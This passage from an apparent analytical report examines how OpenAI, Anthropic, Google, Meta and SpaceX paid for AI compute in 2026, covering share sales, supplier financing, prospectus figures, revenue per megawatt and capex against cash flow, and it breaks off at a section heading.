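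OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of the third quarter. That would last almost three years if the company kept burning cash at its 2026 rate, but less if the burn rises with its commitments. OpenAI may be able to postpone some payments. Friar wrote that the company commits capital in stages as demand appears and negotiates flexible contracts with its suppliers.

### Shares, supplier money and other companies' debt

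The largest single contribution came from a sale of new shares in March 2026. Investors promised $122 billion, more than three times OpenAI's likely revenue for the year, in return for about 14% of the company, which the round valued at $852 billion. A high valuation lets a company buy a great deal of compute while giving up little ownership. At half that valuation, OpenAI would have had to give up nearly 29% of its shares to raise the same amount.

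The March round included a commitment of up to $50 billion from Amazon, which had agreed in February to supply OpenAI with cloud capacity. OpenAI can therefore use part of Amazon's investment to rent capacity from Amazon, an arrangement critics call circular finance.

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab uses the money to buy $10 billion of the chipmaker's chips, which cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $6 billion of gross profit. On net, it has spent $4 billion in cash and owns $10 billion of the lab's shares, so in effect it has paid for the shares in chips. The lab has compute it could not have afforded from its own income, although nobody outside the two companies has paid for any AI work yet.

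The $10 billion of sales is poor evidence of demand, because the seller supplied the money. The chips are real, though, and the arrangement can turn out well for everyone if customers later pay enough for the work the chips do. What the shares cost the chipmaker depends on whether it could have sold the chips to someone else. If they would have gone unsold, the shares cost it $4 billion. In a shortage, it could have sold them to another buyer for $10 billion in cash, so the shares cost it the full $10 billion.

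With a cloud company such as Amazon, the money returns as rent over several years, but the company has to pay for buildings and chips in the meantime, which brings in lenders. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI's main cloud providers in 2026 were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI. CoreWeave has borrowed nearly $50 billion to expand, partly for other customers. In June, Epoch AI projected that five of the largest technology companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, would soon spend more on capex than their operations brought in. To keep building, they would then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

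Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone intend to use the structure of Anthropic's TPU deal to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for frontier labs, including OpenAI, through 2028. These loans don't appear as the lab's own borrowing, but the lenders depend on the rent it pays.

### When revenue disappoints

A lab whose sales fall short can cover the gap with its cash for a while. After that it has to sell more shares, probably at a lower price, or buy less compute. A supplier that had invested in the lab would lose orders, as any supplier would, and its shares in the lab would also lose value.

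If the lab stops paying rent, the companies that own the data centres need another tenant or they may default on their own loans. Lenders can seize the chips, but these will fetch little if other labs are cutting back at the same time. Suppliers would bear some of the losses. Broadcom, for example, guaranteed up to a reported $29 billion in the Anthropic deal, and would have to pay when its own orders were likely to be falling. One safeguard, according to Epoch AI, is that lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so they would still hold much of it if demand weakened early.

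OpenAI's stalled revenue has frightened investors, but there is no sign so far that it has set off such a chain. On 4 December, after the news of the missed targets, CoreWeave's shares fell by 12%, Nvidia's by 8% and South Korea's main share index by 5.2%. OpenAI was not the only cause, since Nvidia's chief executive had faced a hostile Senate hearing the day before. NDTV Profit points out that a revenue miss at OpenAI doesn't in itself mean that anyone has ordered fewer chips.

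But raising money has already become harder. In October OpenAI was seeking about $30 billion at a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion. By December it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion and, according to Forlini, was struggling to complete a smaller round of $20 billion.

A public listing would give OpenAI access to a much larger pool of investors, but the company has put that off as well. It filed confidentially in June 2026, and Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* notes that observers had widely expected it to go public that autumn. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", citing safety concerns. The company now plans to list in 2027. People familiar with the autumn fundraising told Reuters that OpenAI needed the money partly in case a weak market delayed the listing again.

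### Investors in place of customers

OpenAI's case is strong evidence that a company can keep competing without the highest revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $567 million, while OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue and lost $10.9 billion. Yet OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending that year. If each lab could spend only what its customers paid, OpenAI would have had to cut its compute sharply, and Anthropic could have taken over some of the capacity.

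Buying early can also give a company an advantage over a rival that waits for the revenue. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, taekim argues that Altman was right to spend heavily and that Anthropic would be hurt by having underestimated demand. Amodei had complained in December 2025 that some players were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. OpenAI's early contracts gave it more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but its later sales have not kept up with the commitments it made.

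Suppliers have reasons to keep more than one lab in business. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main sources of compute and an investor in OpenAI. It benefits from having several large customers because a single dominant lab could bargain for lower prices or build more of its own equipment. This makes it harder for the lab with the highest revenue to push out the others.

This argument has an important limit, because investors are paying for a share of future earnings and tend to give the most money to the company they expect to earn the most. If they all expect the same winner, outside finance will widen that company's lead. Investors had begun to make such distinctions by April 2026, when Axios cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares. In November Anthropic raised $81 billion in its public offering, while OpenAI was cutting back its own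 round. Epoch AI estimated that month that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Investors had allowed OpenAI to keep buying compute despite its lower revenue, but Anthropic, which had higher sales, was catching up.

OpenAI also needs sums that are becoming large even for the world's biggest investors, and Anthropic is raising money from many of the same funds. Reuters reported that some investors saw OpenAI's hurried October fundraising as an attempt to lock in money that might otherwise go to Anthropic's offering. If OpenAI's $750 billion of commitments includes the $50 billion for 2026, the rest averages $175 billion a year from 2027 to 2030. If its revenue stayed at $50 billion a year and it had no other costs, OpenAI would still have to raise $125 billion a year, slightly more than it raised in its record round.

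## How Anthropic's revenue overtook its compute bill

Until the end of 2025, Anthropic, like OpenAI, spent more on compute than it received in revenue. Within one quarter, its revenue exceeded its compute spending. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the prospectus for its stock-market listing that autumn.

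The table compares revenue with compute spending. The half-year figures come from Tom's Hardware. The quarterly compute figures are approximate because they come from subtracting the half-year figures from two other disclosures. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* gives a compute bill of $7.3 billion for 2025, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives a rise of $14.4 billion, or 329%, over the first nine months of 2026.

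| Period | Revenue | Compute spending | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | 200% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | $2.0 billion | about 150% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.0 billion | $2.9 billion | about 145% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | about 72% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | about 48% |
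| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | about 58% |

For the first half of 2026 as a whole, compute took 55% of revenue.

Part of this improvement comes from Anthropic underestimating demand. It buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so it ordered the capacity for the second quarter of 2026 when it was earning less than $1 billion a quarter. Demand then rose much faster than the supply of chips, and revenue per dollar of compute went from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. A company that underestimates demand looks very profitable until its next chips arrive. Anthropic warned investors that its margins might shrink when new hardware arrived before the revenue to support it.

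The ratio had already fallen to about $1.73 by the third quarter. Customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply, so it bought $5 billion of extra capacity on short contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Some of that capacity was probably for use after September, because otherwise Anthropic's other compute that quarter would have cost less than all its compute in the previous quarter.

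Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. These figures measure spending rather than computing power, and a dollar buys less computing power on a short contract than on a long one.

### A small operating loss and a very large net loss

Anthropic's revenue is close to its running costs. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The loss includes a non-cash charge of $2 billion for a programme that matches donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter.

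Yet Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months. Of that, $94 billion came from an accounting adjustment connected with its financing agreements, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Much of Anthropic's early money came from convertible notes, loans that investors can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $1 billion on a note that converts into a fixed number of shares, and the shares then triple in value, the note is worth about $3 billion. The company has to record the $2 billion increase as a loss, although it has paid nobody anything.

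The charge therefore grows when investors value the company more highly. It was $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. It reflects a real cost to the other shareholders, whose stake in the company shrinks, but it doesn't reduce the budget for chips. The operating losses, which do affect that budget, came to about $1.3 billion over the nine months.

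### Sales through the cloud companies

Comparing Anthropic's revenue with OpenAI's requires a correction because the two companies count sales through cloud companies differently. Suppose a business pays $100 to use a model through a cloud marketplace, and the cloud company keeps $35. Anthropic books $100 of revenue and $35 of costs, while OpenAI would book $65 of revenue. When Microsoft sold OpenAI's models on its own servers, OpenAI received about 20% of the sales, rather than the 65% in this example, until that share ended in April 2026, according to Epoch AI. Customers therefore spend more on OpenAI's models than OpenAI books as revenue.

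In June, before the accounts were public, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warned that Anthropic's method inflated its headline figures. The prospectus makes it possible to estimate by how much. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. Anthropic's fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion from almost nothing a year earlier, to roughly 17% of total revenue.

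Deducting the fees leaves revenue of about $13.6 billion for the half-year and raises compute's share of revenue from 55% to 66%. The same deduction would cut third-quarter revenue from $17 billion to about $14 billion, against OpenAI's $10 billion, so Anthropic's lead is closer to 40% than to 70%. The deduction doesn't change the operating result, because it lowers revenue and costs by the same amount.

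### What a megawatt earns

Analysts often compare AI companies by revenue per megawatt, or annual revenue divided by the power capacity of the computing equipment. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave the best-known estimates on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. He said that a megawatt typically costs $10 million to $15 million a year and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. Anthropic can spend the difference on training.

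Anthropic doesn't publish its capacity in megawatts, so outsiders can only test these numbers roughly. Patel estimated that the company had just under 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and expected it to have more than 5 by the end of the year. If capacity grew from 1.9 to 5.5 gigawatts at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about 3.7 gigawatts in the third quarter. Anthropic's annual compute spending would then be just under $11 million per megawatt, which is within Patel's range, and its annual revenue would be about $18 million per megawatt, well short of $50 million.

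The likely reason is that the $50 million refers only to capacity that serves paying customers. Patel thinks labs use about 40% of their compute for that, which would put Anthropic's revenue at about $46 million per megawatt serving customers. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If the same share applied to its megawatts, Anthropic would have earned at least $68 million for each one that served customers.

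Anthropic's accounts are a better check on Patel's estimates, because this comparison requires no guess about electricity. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and took in $16.29 billion, or $6.80 for every dollar spent. Patel's estimates imply between $3.30 and $5, so he probably underestimated this ratio.

But a return of $6.80 greatly overstates what Anthropic gains by growing. If it stopped spending on research, rivals would soon offer better models and customers would leave. The third-quarter return on all its compute, $1.73 per dollar, is a better measure of the loop. That isn't far above the $1.50 of the invented firm that rented 100 units.

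Suppliers can also take some of the return by charging more. Patel said that rents had begun to rise and SpaceX had leased capacity to Anthropic at $25 million or more per megawatt.

### From $600 billion to $900 billion of commitments

In autumn 2026, the press reported several totals for what Anthropic had promised to spend on compute. They differ mainly in which contracts they include.

| Total | Source of the figure | What it includes |
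|---|---|---|
| over $600 billion | Draft prospectus, October | Existing cloud and computing commitments |
| about $750 billion | Same draft | The same, plus up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
| about $637 billion | First public prospectus, 26 October | Contracts with seven named suppliers |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware, from the same prospectus | Those seven, plus later deliveries of Google-designed chips and an agreement with the chipmaker AMD |
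| $895.4 billion | Amended prospectus, early November | All purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | Figure reported at the listing, 19 November | All purchase commitments and leases |

The draft and the first public version seem to describe almost the same contracts. The commitments that Asianet Newsable listed from the draft total about $498 billion, and the SpaceX lease, worth up to $120.5 billion, would bring that to $618 billion. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* gives $637 billion. The Google and Microsoft contracts grew by about $17 billion before publication, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

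The step to $895.4 billion is harder to trace. About $250 billion must come from contracts that Anthropic didn't describe individually, or that it signed or enlarged after the first version. The later chip deliveries ($125 billion to $150 billion) and the AMD deal (more than $20 billion) can't explain it, because Anthropic left both out of the total for lack of a fixed price. If those two deals go ahead, the total will pass $1 trillion.

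Most of the $895.4 billion isn't due soon. Anthropic expects to incur about half of it by the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, and some contracts run to 2045. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* puts the amount due within twelve months of 30 September at $70.7 billion. Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total $67.8 billion, slightly less than the amount due even before Anthropic's other costs.

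### Whether the loop pays for itself

For one quarter, the third of 2026, Anthropic's revenue from customers narrowly covered its compute bill and its other costs, excluding the donation charge. Those other costs were about $5.7 billion, which left $11.3 billion for a compute bill of $9.8 billion. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments barely changed, from $131.7 billion at the end of June to $131.8 billion at the end of September.

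Each dollar Anthropic spent on compute brought back about $1.15 that it could spend on compute again. With no outside money and no further rise in revenue per dollar, its compute spending could therefore grow by about 15% a quarter, or roughly 70% a year. Actual spending grew nearly fivefold in the year to that quarter, which is more than customers could have paid for at that rate of return. If the world's compute grows 2.5 times a year, computing power would have to become about 30% cheaper every year for 70% annual growth in spending to preserve Anthropic's share.

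The accounts also don't show how much of other people's money the loop uses. When Anthropic rents a chip, its compute bill includes that quarter's rent, but someone else had to buy the chip first. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt to an expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annual revenue run rate was below $9 billion. Lenders agreed to much of that debt before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

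About $15.2 billion of that debt pays for five data centres, through deals similar to the one that finances Anthropic's Google-designed chips. Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies Anthropic, will rent the finished buildings, and Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Lenders committed the money before construction began, relying on the future rent, Google's promise and the buildings as collateral.

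The November listing raised more than twice as much. Investors bought $81.3 billion of shares, including about $2 billion from existing shareholders, and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion at the same price. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's own proceeds at $104.8 billion after fees, more than three times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. Anthropic gave up about a tenth of its shares in return.

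The seven companies were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, the memory maker Micron and TSMC, which manufactures chips for many of the others. All of them stand to sell more if Anthropic expands, as Amazon did when it invested in OpenAI. Of the $26 billion, Google's $10 billion and AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards earlier promises.

With this money, Anthropic could meet its commitments for several years even if its revenue stopped growing. At third-quarter levels, revenue would leave about $45 billion a year for compute. The company would need another $26 billion in the first year and about $71 billion a year after that, if it spread the payments due by 2030 evenly. Its cash and the proceeds of the listing, which total $237 billion, would cover that gap until about autumn 2030. With the chip deliveries and the AMD agreement outside the official total, the money could run out perhaps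 a year earlier. When Amodei warned that a year's error in forecasting growth could bankrupt the company, it did not yet have these reserves.

To pay the $70.7 billion from revenue, with other costs taking the same share as now, Anthropic would need about $107 billion of revenue over the twelve months. That requires growth of 19% a quarter, which means doubling in a year. But if Anthropic only met its existing contracts, its expansion would slow. To keep quadrupling its compute spending, it would need about $100 billion for compute and $152 billion of revenue, which requires growth of 35% a quarter. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. If that pace continues, revenue can pay for the whole expansion, but if the growth rate falls by half, Anthropic will need money from investors again.

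### How long the growth can last

By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate had grown from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion. You and Bye offered two readings of this growth that month, one of which is that it could be a one-off surge that began when coding agents became good enough for everyday work, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. ChatGPT had set off a similar surge. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022 and reached a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, but its revenue only tripled in 2024.

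Alternatively, each improvement in the models might open up new tasks and attract new customers, so the market would keep growing as long as the models kept improving. You and Bye leave the question open. They think the answer depends partly on whether revenue comes from progress in the technology or from diffusion, the gradual spread of existing technology to more users, which usually slows after a few years.

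Anthropic's figures give some support to the idea that AI progress drove its revenue growth. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that for every $100 customers spent in one year, the same customers spent about $900 in the next. Total revenue grew about thirteenfold over the same period. If Anthropic measured both in the same way, roughly 70% of its revenue came from customers it already had a year earlier, so new customers can't explain most of the growth. However, existing customers may simply have been rolling out the same tools to more of their staff.

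The months since August look more like a period of slowing growth. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $71 billion at the end of September, or less than 5% a month. It then jumped to $81 billion in October, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. OpenAI's run rate stayed near $50 billion from September to November. The two companies' combined run rate was about $131 billion at the end of October, which implies growth of 2.5 to 3 times a year since August. That is very fast for companies of this size but well below the more than fourfold growth of 2025.

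October's jump came after Anthropic released two new models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, in September. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with its predecessor. This fits the idea that better models bring new demand, but one month is weak evidence. An earlier slowdown, for example, did not last. Epoch AI noticed that after July 2025, Anthropic's growth had slowed from tenfold to sevenfold a year. The run rate then rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in the first five months of 2026.

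Anthropic also relied on two customers for about a fifth of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*, and about 80% came from customers who pay for what they use and can cut back at any time. An unknown part came from distillation, in which other developers train their own models on Claude's answers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* notes that Anthropic has been trying to limit the practice. If it succeeds, it will lose those sales, but until then it is helping competitors.

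Patel sees a different danger in keeping the strongest models off the market, whether through regulation or caution. He argues that cheaper rivals would then catch up with the models on sale, and revenue per megawatt would stall. Labs earn the most per megawatt when they sell a model nobody else can match, and in 2026 they held back some of their best models for safety reasons. Anthropic also told investors to expect slower growth, possibly much slower.

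The third-quarter figures don't settle the dispute, but Anthropic can pay for the chips it has already ordered even if the optimistic reading is wrong. Doubling its revenue in a year would be slower growth than it has achieved so far. Increasing its share of compute from its own income would be much harder, and would require faster growth than in August and September.

### Wages or software budgets

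AI revenue can grow much further if companies pay for AI out of their wage budgets than if they pay for it out of their software budgets. An estimate by You and Bye puts the whole market for generative AI at nearly $200 billion a year, around a thousandth of the world economy. By a calculation they call very naive, frontier AI's revenue would match the size of today's world economy in about six years if it kept tripling every year. Long before then, AI companies would need to take in a large part of the money that now goes to wages.

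Nobody has published how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from replacing labour and how much comes from selling software tools. Much of the growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, which could count as either. Companies billed by use pay more when Claude does more work, as they would with wages, whether or not it replaces anyone.

A rough calculation suggests that most of what customers pay Anthropic has not yet replaced salaries. Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion would cover 810,000 salaries of $100,000. Customers would be unlikely to replace staff unless AI was much cheaper. If they paid a quarter of the salary, the same revenue would mean more than three million lost jobs, concentrated among office workers and programmers. Such losses would be hard to reconcile with the survey in which nine out of ten executives saw no effect on employment,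 though AI agents were much weaker for most of the three years it covered.

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, estimated what a gigawatt could earn if it ran the equivalent of a million office workers, each worth $100,000 a year. The total would be $100 billion a year, or $100 million per megawatt. Anthropic earns about $18 million per megawatt across its whole fleet, partly because much of the fleet does research and today's models can't do an entire office job. Customers may also keep most of the value, as Dylan Patel believes. He thinks Meta, for example, earns far more by using Claude to improve its advertising systems than Anthropic earns from the work. Such spending doesn't replace an employee or come from an ordinary software budget.

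Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, yet the company's staff had grown by about 170% in a year, to roughly 5,300. Anthropic's hiring is a poor guide to what other companies will do, because its revenue is growing thirteenfold and it has more work than it can handle.

The difference would matter most in a recession. A business that has replaced its programmers with AI can't easily stop paying for it, but one that added Claude to its existing staff can cut its use the same week. If most customers are the second kind, Anthropic's revenue could fall within a quarter, while it would have to keep paying for many of its compute contracts for years.

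## How Google, Meta and SpaceX pay for compute from other income

Google and Meta can buy AI chips with advertising money, so neither has to sell any AI work before bidding against Anthropic or OpenAI. In its prospectus, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic lists as a risk that it competes for compute with companies that have "significantly greater financial resources" and often build rival models. The four largest spenders (Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet) took in about $498 billion of cash from their operations in the first nine months of 2026, 15 times Anthropic's revenue.

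### Google's quarter of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly five million H100-equivalents. OpenAI used about a third as much. But about half of Google's compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents capacity to outside customers and runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Google DeepMind, the company's frontier lab, shares the other half with internal systems such as those that recommend content. Epoch AI's median estimate for DeepMind is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, slightly less than OpenAI's 1.7 million, though DeepMind's actual figure could be anywhere between 1 million and 2.5 million.

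Google could therefore give DeepMind much more compute without buying any chips. If it took back everything it rents to outsiders, DeepMind's compute might nearly double, but Google would lose the rental income and break its contracts.

Google also designs its own chips, called TPUs, so it avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin, although it still pays other firms to make them. The latest generation has one chip for training (the TPU 8t) and another for running finished models (the TPU 8i). Techzine's *Quarterly results* reports that Google Cloud will supply TPUs directly to some customers. Anthropic had already arranged access to up to a million TPUs in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic plans to secure up to one million Google TPUs by 2026*.

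Google Cloud brought in $20 billion of Alphabet's $109.9 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to City AM's *Big Tech results*. Much of the rest came from search advertising. Google's managers admitted in the autumn that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. If people move from search to chatbots, Google could lose some of the income it uses to outbid other chatbot makers for computing power.

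### Meta's advertising

Meta has no cloud business. Advertising brings in about 98% of its income, according to *Meta set to raise $25 bn in its biggest-ever bond sale* (Singh, 2025). Even so, Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and it plans capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026.

Some of this advertising money depends on AI. Large AI models choose which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram, and Meta's executives said in October 2025 that AI spending was already improving these systems. Outside estimates suggest the systems used about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025. So even without selling models, Meta has a compute feedback loop in which better AI increases advertising sales, which pay for more chips.

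Meta spent $35 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, about $2.1 billion more than the roughly $33 billion its operations brought in. At that rate, its operations produce $132 billion a year, enough to build about 3.5 gigawatts of data centres annually at Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt. At third-quarter levels, Anthropic had about $45 billion a year left from customer revenue to spend on compute, enough to keep about 4 gigawatts running at its average cost. Meta's advertising income could therefore add nearly as much capacity each year as Anthropic's customer revenue can keep running in total, although Meta has other uses for the money and for many of the chips.

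Even so, Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026) describes Meta's plan to sell about $35 billion of stock at once and up to $60 billion later, probably starting in 2027. Meta still had $82 billion in cash and securities, far more than it needed to cover a $2 billion shortfall. But it has committed to about $825 billion of future spending, more than six years of operating cash flow at the third-quarter rate. Meta's advertising income can still pay for an enormous computing fleet, but not for all the growth the company wants.

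### Capex catches up with cash flow

The other large spenders are in a similar position. The table combines nine-month figures from the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* with third-quarter figures from Finance.ua. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capex.

| Company | Capex, January–September 2026 | Capex, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter |
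|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $175.7 billion | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $132 billion | over $50 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $106 billion | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $83.1 billion | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Total | $496.7 billion | $207 billion | about −$26 billion |

Capex was 64% of the four companies' operating cash flow in the first nine months of 2025 and almost 100% a year later. They planned to spend another $232 billion by the end of December, which would bring the year's total to about $730 billion.

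Over the year, capex grew by 93% and operating cash flow by only 24%. A company can let spending outpace cash flow like this only while it has unspent income or can raise outside money. Epoch AI says AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If the four companies could spend only their operating cash flow, and it kept growing by 24% a year, the computing power they buy could grow by about 60% a year. Chip sales have recently grown much faster, by about 2.5 times a year.

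The companies have turned to outside money instead. Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares in those nine months, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same period of 2025, and Alphabet enlarged its share offerings to $84.75 billion. The four and the cloud company Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The article also reports that Bank of America expects hyperscalers to spend up to $1,163 billion on capex in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations bring in. Shareholders are uneasy about this. The four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results, and Alphabet's shares fell by 13%.

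Amazon, Microsoft and Google build much of their capacity to rent out, including to OpenAI and Anthropic, so not all of this capital spending should be counted as competition with the frontier labs for compute. The same data centre can support its owner's AI work one year and a customer's the next.

### Why SpaceX rented chips to Anthropic

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, had no profitable older business. It built its Colossus data centres in and around Memphis unusually fast and with investors' money. Its sales could not have paid for them, since the AI business's operating losses quadrupled in 2025 to more than $6 billion, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). In February 2026 xAI merged with Musk's rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, in a deal that Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion*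 (2026) values at $1.25 trillion.

Merging with SpaceX gave xAI a share in the income from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite-internet service. Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, calls Starlink and the related connectivity operations the company's main financial engine. But those operations made $2.4 billion in operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, enough to cover about 15% of the $16.4 billion SpaceX put into AI capital expenditure that quarter.

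In May 2026 SpaceX gained another source of income when Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, about 325,000 Nvidia chips in total. Colossus 1 alone holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of xAI's compute at the end of 2025. Adding it to Anthropic's compute at that time would have raised Anthropic's total by a quarter.

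SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 partly for technical reasons. It had trouble linking the site to its other data centres because the connections had delays and the chips were mismatched, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. These problems do the most harm in training, where thousands of chips must keep exchanging results. Answering customers' requests is easier to divide into separate jobs, and Tom Brown, Anthropic's compute chief, said Anthropic would use Colossus for this. SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, according to the prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026).

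The lease would have made sense even if the chips had worked perfectly. SpaceX's AI business took in $813 million in the third quarter of 2025 and ended the quarter with 0.6 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. That comes to about $5 million a year per megawatt, including sales at the social network X. By Dylan Patel's figures, Anthropic paid at least $25 million in rent per megawatt and earned about $46 million from each megawatt that served customers. Both companies gain at any rent between $5 million and $46 million. The $5 million figure somewhat understates what xAI earned from each megawatt that served customers, because xAI used many of its chips for training, but it could not have matched Anthropic's revenue per megawatt without far more customers.

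Anthropic could outbid the chips' own owner because its models earned more from them, which is the compute feedback loop working in the leader's favour. But the rent also starts a loop for SpaceX, which can use the money to buy more chips. Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* puts the cost of building a gigawatt at $30 billion to $50 billion, or $30 million to $50 million per megawatt. Before electricity and other running costs, rent of $25 million per megawatt a year would repay that in 14 to 24 months, and three years' rent on one megawatt could build another 1.5 to 2.5.

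SpaceX has done the same. Its computing capacity reached 1.7 gigawatts in September 2026, and it expected to have about 3 gigawatts by the end of the year and to add another 10 in 2027. The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump* reports that its AI unit had revenue of $7.6 billion in the third quarter, mostly from renting out compute, and an operating profit of $431 million. Google is one of the customers renting compute, reportedly for about $920 million a month.

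But rent doesn't yet pay for the expansion. SpaceX as a whole spent $10 billion more than it took in that quarter. It plans $278 billion of capital expenditure for 2027, which would build 5.6 to 9.3 gigawatts at Hargreaves Lansdown's prices. To add 10 gigawatts, it would need other companies to own some of the equipment. An affiliate of the investment firm Apollo has already agreed to buy chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX for about $40 billion in total.

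### Suppliers that own part of their customer

Amazon and Google have closer ties to Anthropic than SpaceX does. They rent it compute and resell its models, but also develop competing models. After Anthropic's November listing, Amazon owned 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%. Asianet Newsable values the stakes at about $159 billion and $147 billion at the offer price.

At the rates of the first half of 2026, Google would keep about $35 of a $100 sale of Claude through its cloud, and would get another $55 back as rent if Anthropic got all its compute there. The actual rent is lower because Anthropic has several suppliers, and Google has to pay for the chips and electricity it provides. Still, Google can make good money when a customer chooses Claude over its own Gemini models.

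The fee also seems to have risen. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports a Reuters calculation that cloud companies kept about 16% of such sales in 2025, less than half the rate in the first half of 2026. The comparison is rough because the 2026 fees may include payments to other resellers. If it is right, the cloud companies are taking a growing share of the income that Anthropic could otherwise spend on compute.

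Google's shares in Anthropic reduce its reason to compete with Anthropic but don't remove it. If a dollar of profit moves from Google to Anthropic, Google's stake returns only about 14 cents of it. *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026) reports further worries from the prospectus: the cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and could favour their own models, and the relationships have already drawn the attention of antitrust authorities.

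### When a rival might stop selling

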